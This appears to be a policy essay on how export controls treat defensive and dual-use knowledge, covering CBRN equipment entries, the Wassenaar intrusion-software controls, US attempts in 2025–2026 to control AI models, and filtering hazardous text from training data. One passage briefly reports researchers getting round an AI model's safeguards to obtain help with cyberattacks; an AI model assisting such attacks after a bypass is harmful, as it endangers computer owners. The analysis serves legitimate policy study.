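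Technology for masks and detectors is controlled because an army that intends to use poison gas has to protect its own soldiers, so this equipment can support an attack as well as a defence. The control is lighter than the one on pathogens. The government controls most of this technology for national security reasons, and a licence exception often lets companies send it to friendly countries without applying for a licence. A filter that removed everything under 1E001 would have no such exception.

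Entry 1A004 excludes safety equipment limited by design to the hazards of civil industries such as mining, farming and medicine. Under a technical note, however, the entry still covers equipment that has passed tests to national standards, or otherwise proved effective, against chemical, biological or radioactive agents, even if hospitals use it. A respirator maker who proves that a product works against nerve gas may bring that product's design under export control.

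Many detectors recognise a substance by comparing their readings with a stored library. A separate paragraph, 1E002.g, controls libraries specially designed for the detectors in 1A004. Such a library is clearly useful to defenders, and it would generally be more useful for recognising an agent than for making one.

How the list treats operating knowledge depends on which entry a detector falls under. Suppose a company sells three detectors that all warn of nerve gas:

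- The first is an ordinary civilian model under 1A004, and no entry covers instructions for using it.
- The second is a toxic gas monitor under 2B351, an entry that, according to the Federal Register, includes monitors designed to run continuously and detect chemical warfare agents or their precursors. Entry 2E301 covers "use" technology for it, but under the all-six reading an operating manual alone is not enough.
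- The third is a military model under 1A607. Entry 1E607 names operation separately, so the operating manual alone can need a licence.

This last rule applies mainly to things that protect people, such as decontamination equipment and pre-filled injectors of nerve gas antidotes. The exception is military equipment that spreads tear gas, which 1A607 also covers. In this part of the list, then, BIS controls operating knowledge most tightly where its main value is defensive. That makes sense for a government that wants to keep a military advantage, but somebody trying to help defenders would choose the opposite.

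### Fermenters and sprayers

Entry 2B352 covers equipment for handling biological materials, including high-containment laboratories, fermenters, separators, dryers, air-supplied protective suits, machines that make DNA, and spraying systems for aircraft. Hospitals and universities own some of this equipment. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Items controlled under ECCN 1A004, 2B351, 2B352, & 2D352 (Equipment)* (2023) sets out the entry alongside those for gas monitors and protective equipment.

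Entry 2E301 covers "use" technology for everything in 2B352, including both protective suits for laboratory workers and systems that spray a fine mist from aircraft. Any decision a government or developer makes about "use" technology under this entry therefore applies to both.

Knowing how to operate a fermenter is also close to production knowledge, since people run fermenters to grow something. A vaccine manufacturer and a weapons maker could follow the same manual, but to make much of a particular organism, either would also have to know what that organism needs. The sprayer is a worse case, because somebody who already has an agent and a suitable machine doesn't need to know how to design or manufacture either one. The only technical knowledge they still lack may be how to operate the machine.

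American law does little about this, because it controls "use" technology only when it covers all six listed activities, which leaves a simple operating manual uncontrolled. The Australia Group's definition joins the activities with "or", so a member that followed the wording literally would control the manual. Even then, an exporter could send the manual with any machine approved for export, as part of the minimum that the customer needs.

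Much equipment is not on the lists. The Australia Group does not control fermenters under 20 litres or small crop-spraying drones, and only proposes that governments make companies aware of them. Instructions for such machines are outside the controls, whether they cover development, production or use, unless they also contain technology for a listed item. The lists also differ from each other. The group's October 2025 list covers machines that make strands of DNA too short to fall under the American entry as it stood in August 2026.

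### Ten kinds of document

The table below applies the American entries to ten kinds of document. It assumes that each document is unpublished, that any document dealing with a listed item contains some information peculiar to that item, that the recipient is in a country for which the entry requires a licence, and that no research exclusion applies. Charatsis considers the basic research exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States, as the H5N1 case showed. The results follow from the wording of the entries, and a licensing officer could reach a different result for several documents.

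| Document | Stage | Likely legal result | Value to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guideline or outbreak report | None | Outside the technology entries | High, for doctors and health agencies |
| Detection protocol that does not grow the agent | None for the agent; perhaps use of an instrument | Outside 1E001; other entries matter only if the instrument is listed | High, for clinics and testing laboratories |
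| Protocol for growing a culture to confirm a diagnosis | Production of the agent | 1E001 covers the steps peculiar to the organism | High, for a small number of laboratories |
| Vaccine manufacturing record | Production of the vaccine and often of the agent | 1E001 covers making the agent but not bottling the vaccine | High, for manufacturers and regulators |
| Design file for a gas mask filter | Development or production | 1E001, through 1A004 | High, for equipment makers |
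| Operating manual for a military detector | Operation | 1E607 | High, for soldiers and emergency crews |
| Operating manual for a listed fermenter or sprayer | Use of the machine | Outside 2E301 unless it covers all six activities | High for vaccine makers in the case of the fermenter; low for the sprayer |
| Procedure for destroying a laboratory's cultures | Disposal | 1E351 covers steps peculiar to the agent | High, for laboratory staff |
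| Decontamination manual for a building | No clear stage | Probably outside, since a contaminated wall is not an isolated culture | High, for clean-up crews |
| Study of how a release would spread through a building | None | Outside these entries, though the arms rules might apply | High, for emergency planners |

Documents outside the controls serve far more people than those inside. Thousands of doctors may need a treatment guideline, but only a few companies need the record of how to make a particular vaccine. Discarding only the production documents about an agent would be clearly better than discarding everything about it.

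Counting readers understates the loss, however, because front-line defenders depend on the few specialists. Nurses need the vaccines that specialists make, and clean-up crews need the masks that specialists design. Under export law, these specialists can apply for a licence, and officials who know their identity can approve it. Without a similar procedure, a filter would permanently block them from the knowledge they need.

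Errors in the other direction, where the line misses material that helps attackers, are less common in the table but could be more serious. The sprayer manual has little value to most defenders, yet 2E301 probably does not cover it. The study of a release is useful both to people who plan evacuations and to anyone who wants to cause a release, and classifying it as development, production or use does not help distinguish between them.

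A whole document is often too large to classify as one unit. A vaccine manufacturing record may contain a chapter on growing the organism and others on purity tests, storage and bottling. An exporter can remove the first chapter and send the others without a licence under 1E001, because the law controls particular information rather than the file that contains it. The company's staff can separate the two fairly easily, since they know which steps are specific to the organism and which they would use for any vaccine.

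## How a control on intrusion software caught security researchers

Governments have already tried controlling development knowledge in computer security, and they had to rewrite the control because it also covered defenders' work. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted it in December 2013 to restrain companies that sold spying software to repressive governments. But people who find and repair security flaws need much of the same knowledge as people who write such software. In December 2017 the members amended the control to exempt two kinds of protective work.

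### The 2013 controls

The Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, revealed that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). France and Britain each proposed a new control. According to Privacy International (2018), a British charity that campaigns against unlawful surveillance, France acted after evidence emerged that a French company, Amesys, had supplied Gaddafi's Libya with equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The French proposal covered large systems of that kind and caused little argument.

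Britain's proposal on "intrusion software" was aimed at commercial products that let police and intelligence agencies secretly take data from one person's phone or computer and control the device remotely. FinFisher was one such product, and the Italian company Hacking Team sold another.

Under the Wassenaar definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

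The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They controlled the things around it:

| Item | Controlled in 2013? | Later American entry |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and equipment that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Yes | 4A005 |
| Software that does the same | Yes | 4D004 |
| Technology for developing, producing or using those systems and that software | Yes | 4E001.a |
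| Technology for developing intrusion software | Yes | 4E001.c |
| Intrusion software itself | No | None |

British officials told Privacy International that they had left out the intrusion software itself to protect researchers, who send one another samples of malicious software to study, and people with infected phones, who carry a copy whenever they cross a border. A control on the software could have put both groups in breach of export law.

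The resulting technology entry was unusual because it controlled knowledge of how to develop an item that the members had left uncontrolled. Export controls normally cover knowledge about goods that are themselves controlled, as 1E001 does for the pathogens in 1C351. The members named only development, which makes sense for software, since producing another copy takes no skill.

### How explaining a flaw became development

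A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A researcher who finds a vulnerability often shows that it is real by writing a proof of concept, an exploit that does something harmless, such as opening the computer's calculator. The researcher then sends the proof of concept privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, with an explanation of how it works.

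Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, pointed out that most proofs of concept meet the definition of intrusion software, because they make a program carry out outside instructions that its developers never intended. Researchers could still export the code, since the members had not listed intrusion software itself. But an explanation of the code could be controlled as development technology, because development includes design research, analysis, and building and testing prototypes. Those activities cover most of what a researcher writes down while producing a working proof of concept.

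BIS tried to separate vulnerability research from the development of intrusion software in guidance that Bratus reproduces. BIS would not control information about how to look for a vulnerability, what causes it or how to test it, but it would control information required to develop, test, refine or evaluate intrusion software, such as how to make an exploit work reliably despite a computer's defences.

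Bratus objected that vendors care most about the flaws on the controlled side of this line, because repairing a flaw is not urgent if existing defences already block the exploit. He also doubted that anyone could separate understanding the cause of a previously unknown flaw from being able to exploit it, just as someone who learns the quadratic formula can then solve quadratic equations.

The digital rights group EFF (2015) found the guidance contradictory. Under one answer, a researcher could send a vendor a proof of concept without a licence, but under another, information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. EFF could not see how a researcher could send a working proof of concept without breaking the second rule.

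Two limits that usually narrow technology controls gave little help here. One is the "required" test, which exempts general skills and controls only what is peculiar to the listed item. Doctors and vaccine bottlers can often work without that peculiar information, but a vendor repairing a flaw needs to know exactly what is peculiar to the exploit.

The exclusion for published information worked against defenders. A researcher could have freed an explanation of a flaw from control by posting it online, but attackers could then have read it before the vendor fixed the flaw. Sending the explanation only to the vendor was safer, but could require a licence because the information remained unpublished and therefore controlled.

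### The American proposal of May 2015

European Union countries began applying the 2013 controls at the start of 2015. The United States published its version for comment on 20 May, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). As researchers had feared, the controlled development technology would include "proprietary research" into weaknesses in computers and other networked devices and ways of exploiting them.

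BIS proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions would have applied. It would have looked favourably on exports to most American subsidiaries, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused to license anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about. Researchers report flaws because the vendor doesn't know about them, so this policy of refusal appeared to cover their ordinary work.

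The proposal also withdrew an exemption for software that anyone can buy in shops or online. Privacy International reported that British officials were relying on that exemption to protect security researchers, because they believed that nearly all software for testing defences was open source or on general sale. The American control was therefore stricter than the British one, although both came from the same international text.

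The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It received almost 300 comments, which its *Information Security Controls* (2021) later grouped into three complaints: the entries were too broad and described their targets inaccurately, they placed a heavy and unnecessary licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on development technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

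Bratus gave the example of his graduate students from abroad, who did much of their work with industry under non-disclosure agreements. His group could study "smart grid" electrical devices only because it had signed one. Information covered by such an agreement is not published, so discussing it with a foreign student could have been a deemed export that needed a licence.

He also listed defensive products that the wording on equipment and software would have covered:

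- Sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which antivirus companies run captured malicious software to study it, are designed to communicate with intrusion software.
- Some rescue tools are themselves exploits. Cisco had recently released one that took advantage of a flaw in a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files.
- Some programs search for vulnerabilities automatically and write a proof of concept for each one, so they generate intrusion software.

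BIS had said in its guidance that the only defensive products it knew the rule would catch were those for penetration testing, in which a system's owner hires someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Bratus's list suggests that BIS had not understood how defenders work. He argued that the rule would even favour attackers, because defenders have to protect whole organisations and cannot do so without automated tools.

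BIS did not issue the rule. It could have rewritten its proposal, but much of the difficulty came from the wording that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2013, so the United States went back to them to seek changes.

### The 2017 amendments

In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed altogether, according to Hinck. Any change needed the consent of all 41 members. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reported that at the December meeting the members accepted minor wording changes but not the American requests. Members of both parties in Congress urged the new administration to keep trying, and the American delegation brought technical experts from the security industry.

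In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries on equipment and software. The entries had referred to the "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software, and now refer to its "command and control". A sandbox communicates with malicious software but doesn't direct it against anyone, so it probably falls outside the new wording. The members also exempted software that does nothing except install updates with the owner's permission, provided that it does not install intrusion software or the tools that control it.

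The third change dealt with knowledge. A new note says that the technology controls do not apply to two activities, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later copied into American law:

| Activity | What a person does | With whom | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure | Identifies, reports or communicates a vulnerability, or analyses it with the recipient | People or organisations responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair | Resolving the vulnerability |
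| Cyber incident response | Exchanges necessary information about a security incident | People or organisations responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair | Addressing the incident |

A second note preserves governments' right to check that people who rely on the exemption qualify for it.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, praised the changes in comments to CyberScoop, which reported that researchers doing this work would no longer need to worry about licences to sell or share their tools abroad. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that the industry could now "breathe easier".

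The reference to tools overstated the exemption. The note on the two activities belongs to the technology entry, so it exempts an explanation of a flaw but not controlled software sent with it. Hinck also noticed that the members had not narrowed the definition of intrusion software, so a security product used for anything other than the two activities could still be controlled. For example, the controls could cover programs that write proofs of concept automatically, because the entries still include the "generation" of intrusion software.

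### The American licence exception

The United States took almost four more years to add the revised controls to its own regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in October 2021 and later delayed its effective date from January to 7 March 2022. The bureau received only twelve comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2022), compared with almost 300 in 2015.

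The rule added the entries in the first table and a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. The exception covers software and equipment as well as technology, so it partly fills the gap in the Wassenaar note. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out its limits as of August 2026:

| Recipient | Can an exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country (Country Groups E:1 and E:2) | No |
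| A government body of a country of concern (any part of Country Group D) | No, apart from some help for police, courts and national response teams in a few friendlier countries |
| A private recipient in a country of national security or arms embargo concern (D:1 or D:5) | Only for vulnerability disclosure, incident response or deemed exports, or if the recipient is in a favoured category |
| Most other recipients | Yes |
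| Anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of a planned intrusion | No |

The favoured recipients are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions, and subsidiaries of American companies. The exception lets them receive the items connected with intrusion software, but not the network surveillance systems that France had proposed controlling.

BIS revised the exception in May 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported that the revision narrowed some of the concessions for government bodies and further defined which bodies count as government. The current definition of a government body includes airports, railways and utilities in which a government owns at least a quarter of the voting shares. It excludes the favoured recipients, so a public hospital in a country of concern can apparently receive a defensive tool that a public airport there cannot.

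Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that the note on technology applies whoever the recipient is, but the licence exception, ACE, has no general allowance for disclosure to governments in Group D. An American researcher can therefore explain a flaw to such a government's response team, if the team is responsible for repairing it, but may need a licence to send the team a controlled tool for dealing with the same flaw.

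The last row of the table applies when the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system without its owner's permission. A penetration tester and a criminal may do the same things to a computer with the same software. ACE distinguishes them by the owner's consent, which only the tester has.

BIS expected the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year and $2,520 in paperwork costs. That figure covers the time spent filling in applications but not the work of deciding whether one is needed, which could easily cost a small company or an independent researcher more.

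### Recipients and purposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) state that whether the two exclusions apply "depends on the end use and the end user". People who may be responsible for repairs include network administrators, software developers, incident response teams and organisers of "bug bounty" schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws.

Suppose a researcher in the United States has written an unpublished explanation of how a proof of concept works, and that it counts as technology for developing intrusion software. Every row of the table below concerns this same document. The table uses Vietnam as an example of a country of national security concern. Law360 listed it as one in 2022.

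| Recipient and purpose | 2015 proposal | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor in France, to repair the flaw | Licence needed | No licence, because the technology note applies |
| A private researcher in France, for general study | Licence needed | No licence, because ACE applies |
| A vendor in Vietnam, to repair the flaw | Licence needed | No licence, because the technology note applies |
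| A private researcher in Vietnam, for general study | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A company in France that the sender knows will break into other people's systems | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The document concerns development in all five rows. Under the 2015 proposal, that was enough to require a license, although BIS might have approved some applications readily. The amended rules separate the rows by who receives the document and why, which a reader can't tell from the stage it concerns or, usually, from its text. The drafters could not have achieved this by replacing "development" with "production" or "use", because that would have exempted the spyware designer along with the researcher.

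The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests deciding whether a training course qualifies by asking who is being trained, why, what they are taught, and what they will do with it. Only the third question is about the content. A course on a given vulnerability can qualify if it teaches people to find and fix it, but not if it teaches a foreign body to exploit it in an offensive operation.

In one of BIS's examples, an American professional plans to train the incident response staff of a partner company in a D:1 country. The partner then invites a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants. BIS says that the company's own staff can take part under ACE, but that the officials' expected presence means a licence is needed, even though the content of the training hasn't changed.

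The exemptions still do not cover some defensive work. When researchers share findings for general study, the recipient is usually not responsible for repairing anything, so the exchange does not count as vulnerability disclosure. Bratus most wanted to protect this kind of exchange, since he and his colleagues study many attacks to design defences against whole classes of them. ACE now meets much of his objection by allowing such exchanges with private researchers in most countries and with most foreign students in the United States, but it does not allow them with independent researchers in D:1 and D:5 countries.

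BIS rewrote its 2015 proposal, but it did not change the text of ACE between May 2022 and August 2026, so it evidently found ACE workable enough to keep. This is only weak evidence that researchers are content, because someone who decides not to share a finding never files an application and may never complain.

### The case that the fears were overstated

Privacy International's comment on the 2015 proposal contains most of the argument against the researchers. British licensing officials had told the charity that they designed the control to protect research. They did not mean it primarily for exploits, proofs of concept, private reports of vulnerabilities, conference talks or commercial testing tools. The charity thought many of these would fall outside the control anyway, because they were public, counted as fundamental research, or did not meet the definitions. Under those definitions,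 software has to be "specially designed" for intrusion, and technology has to be "required" for developing it.

The proposal might also have been less restrictive in practice than its text suggested. BIS expected to issue broad licences covering many exports at once, and it believed that encryption controls already applied to most of the products concerned. Many of the objectors were security companies with sales at stake. The control did reach its intended target in Europe. Hacking Team had customers in some 45 countries, including Sudan and Ethiopia, and documents leaked from the company in July 2015 showed that it believed it now needed individual licences for exports outside the Wassenaar countries.

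These points make the most alarming predictions look exaggerated, especially the claim that BIS was about to make hacking a crime. A researcher who sent a vendor only the code and a description of the flaw would probably have been safe. But the proposal never took effect, so nobody knows how many licence applications BIS would have refused or how long researchers would have waited for a decision.

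The drafters' intentions are also less reassuring than they seem, because a researcher facing penalties has to go by the text. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, observed that the new language did not clearly accomplish what its supporters intended. Privacy International had campaigned for the control, but it shared the researchers' concern and asked for explicit exemptions. It noted that much security research never becomes public, and that publishing some of it would help attackers. The researchers were right on the narrower point that the 2013 text covered legitimate explanations of how an exploit works.

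## When an AI model is itself treated as controlled technology

Export rules classify a drawing or a manual by the item it concerns, but a general-purpose AI model doesn't concern any one item. People may use the same model to learn how to service a fermenter, translate a contract and find a flaw in a web server. The United States has nevertheless put AI models under export control twice, in January 2025 through an entry on the control list and in June 2026 through a letter to one company.

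### The entry for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a technology entry for weights, 4E091, to the computer category.

According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. A company would have needed a licence to export them to any country. BIS expected to approve exports to a group of close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and to refuse most others.

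BIS explained that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts "protocols and troubleshooting information" for designing and producing weapons. This concerns development and production knowledge, especially in the hands of beginners, whom the "required" test does little to stop. But the entry mentioned neither a stage nor a weapon. It used the amount of training as a rough measure of what a model could do. It would therefore have covered a model trained only on poetry if the training was long enough, but could have missed a small model specialising in dangerous biology.

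Published weights were exempt, like other published information, and could raise the threshold for closed models. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, because the public already had a model trained with more.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out at the time. BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and states that BIS never enforced the earlier rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission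 also removed 4E091.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

4E091 was still in the regulations, unenforced, when the government next tried to control a model, although lawyers and journalists sometimes wrote as if it had disappeared in 2025. This time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a letter rather than the list, writing to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 about its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could have either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

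The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

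Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

The government acted after hearing that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and could get its help with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

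On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

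Like the licence exception for cybersecurity tools, the partial exemption depended on who the recipient was. Lutnick referred to "appropriate safeguards", but the exemption did not distinguish between the subjects Mythos could be asked about. An organisation in the annex could ask about anything the model would discuss, while a foreign company outside it could not use the model.

### Two legal grounds and a missing item

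The letter of 12 June cited two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will serve military intelligence in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

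Neither fits easily. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for the first (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The second concerns particular countries, yet the letter also covered a Canadian accountant using Fable in Toronto. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding about military intelligence some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it.

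The definition of technology raises a more basic difficulty. Section 744.22(b) does not require an item to be on the control list, so it didn't matter that no one was enforcing 4E091. But it does require an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology, and technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Lutnick's letter did not identify anything that Mythos or Fable was necessary to develop, produce or use. As Mayer Brown observes, the American definition does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, and its drafters presumably meant the kind that engineers build or calculate with.

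The department could have named a specific item. Since its concern was hacking, the most obvious choices were the tools for operating intrusion software in 4D004, or intrusion software itself, whose development technology falls under 4E001.c. It would then have been clear what the licence requirement was aimed at, but the requirement would have been hard to limit to that item. The weights that hold knowledge of intrusion software also contribute to ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove them the way a vaccine maker can remove one chapter of a manufacturing record.

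The department could also have called the models software. That would have avoided the problem of the missing item, because software does not have to be necessary for anything else. But it would have weakened the ban inside the United States, leaving out many of the people the government wanted to exclude, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule excludes compiled object code, and a model in operation seems closer to object code than to source code.

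### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if a model is controlled technology, a licence is needed only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers it. Most people use Fable by sending a question over the internet to computers that Anthropic controls and receiving an answer. They never receive the weights. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

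| Object of control | What a foreign user receives | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, unless the person is an employee who can get at them | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | The text of the answer | Arguable, if the answer is necessary for a controlled item |
| Any access to the model | Whatever answers the person asks for | Doubtful |

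The letter appears to have covered all three. A control on the weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

BIS's past practice is the best evidence that access is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In October 2023, BIS conceded that its chip rules might let China rent computing power it could not buy, and said it was still considering a response, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House probably would not have passed the bill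 if its members thought BIS already had that power, although one chamber's vote does not decide what an existing law means.

The wording of the rules mostly supports the same conclusion. BIS explained in 2016 that merely theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. Someone who reads Fable's answers learns little about its weights or design.

The best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities in this way. If answers can be used to rebuild part of the model, providing enough of them starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. In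 any case, distillation is a stronger reason to limit customers who send millions of questions than to ban a person who sends ten.

The same essay suggests that the regulations might not have covered Anthropic at all, because they exempt widely distributed software as published. This argument is less convincing, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but none of them could obtain a copy of it.

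In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to chips without calling access an export. The rule that removed 4E091 also requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule controls the chips, which have to be shipped or transferred, so the same method would be harder to use for a model whose weights never leave the developer's own computers.

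### The government's defence and the lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026), and added that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses such risks. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, but Kessler said the law did not require them to, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licence applications.

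Officials have a reasonable case for moving quickly when they believe that a model already in use could help an enemy break into computers. Adding an entry to the control list can take months, and a foreign government could do a great deal with the model in that time. Rozenshtein, who doubted that access is an export, still called the general legal framework "facially plausible". But Kessler's reported defence addressed risk and procedure, and did not explain what item the models were technology for or why sending an answer to a customer exports the model. He also told the committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for companies that did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models, which suggests that officials valued the letter partly as a way to pressure companies.

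A lawsuit could have settled these questions, but it ended before any judge ruled. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which another statute protects from control. The department removed the restriction a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own lawyers. The letter therefore remains a precedent in practice, though no court has approved it.

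### Answers assembled from public knowledge

Some lawyers would treat each answer, rather than the model, as a possible export. This avoids the argument about access, because an answer clearly reaches the user. Just Security argues that answers can already be controlled, because the American definitions depend on what information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it.

That seems right as a reading of the definition, but most of what a model learns from is published and therefore outside the EAR. Whether its answers are outside too depends on what they contain. The table assumes that a model in the United States is answering a user in a country for which the relevant entry requires a licence:

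| Answer | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The contents of a published article, in the same words or different ones | Published, so outside the EAR |
| A general account of how to grow bacteria | Not "required" for a listed pathogen, so outside 1E001 |
| A new procedure peculiar to a listed pathogen, combined from many public papers | Arguably inside 1E001 |
| A confidential production drawing that was in the training data | Controlled if it is "required" for a listed item |
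| Invented instructions that do not work | Probably not technology, since nobody needs them to make anything |

Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects* warns of the fourth case, in which a model repeats or combines controlled information that its developer trained it on. This case is the easiest to decide, because a leak through a model differs little from a leak by e-mail.

The third case is the difficult one. The argument for control is that a new result is not public merely because the methods behind it are, as a Dutch court reasoned in its H5N1 judgment, since annulled.

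On balance, the case for controlling a model's answer is stronger than the case against, provided that the answer is new and specific to a listed item. One could argue that the answer is effectively published, like a journal article, because any subscriber to the model can ask the same question. But a journal's subscribers all get the same article, whereas a model produces an answer only when someone asks, and the next person may get a different one.

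An AI provider would find that conclusion hard to apply. A company that e-mails a drawing abroad has the drawing in front of it and knows the addressee. An AI provider would have to decide within seconds whether an answer was correct, whether anyone had already published its substance, whether it was "required" for a listed item and what nationality the user had. Nationality matters because the same answer would not be an export if the user was an American in the United States, but Anthropic could not establish even that in June.

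Requiring a licence in advance for every answer a model might give would not help. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that these answers do not yet exist, so the government would again be controlling potential access.

According to Just Security, American agencies have issued no authoritative guidance on the answers AI models give. The three advisory opinions deal with software used over the internet. In separate guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that an exporter may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China, but its example is the sale of chips to a data centre that will train the model. Providers therefore have to use definitions written for blueprints and manuals to work out whether a particular answer needs a licence.

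## Whether the categories could decide what an AI model is trained on

A provider that checks an AI model's answers has to judge each one in seconds, often without knowing who asked. A developer that removes dangerous texts before training can take weeks to choose them and needs to do so only once for each model, but it needs a rule for choosing. Developers have so far mostly chosen by subject, and nobody seems to have tried sorting training data by whether it concerns development, production or use.

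### How developers filter now

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of filtering hazardous text out of training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on the whole corpus and others on a version without texts related to biological threats.

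To find those texts, the team started with about 15,000 scientific papers that specialists had marked as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted a list of 6,178 technical terms from the papers. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. In the strict version, the team discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, the team ran the flagged documents through a classifier trained on about 200,000 labelled documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

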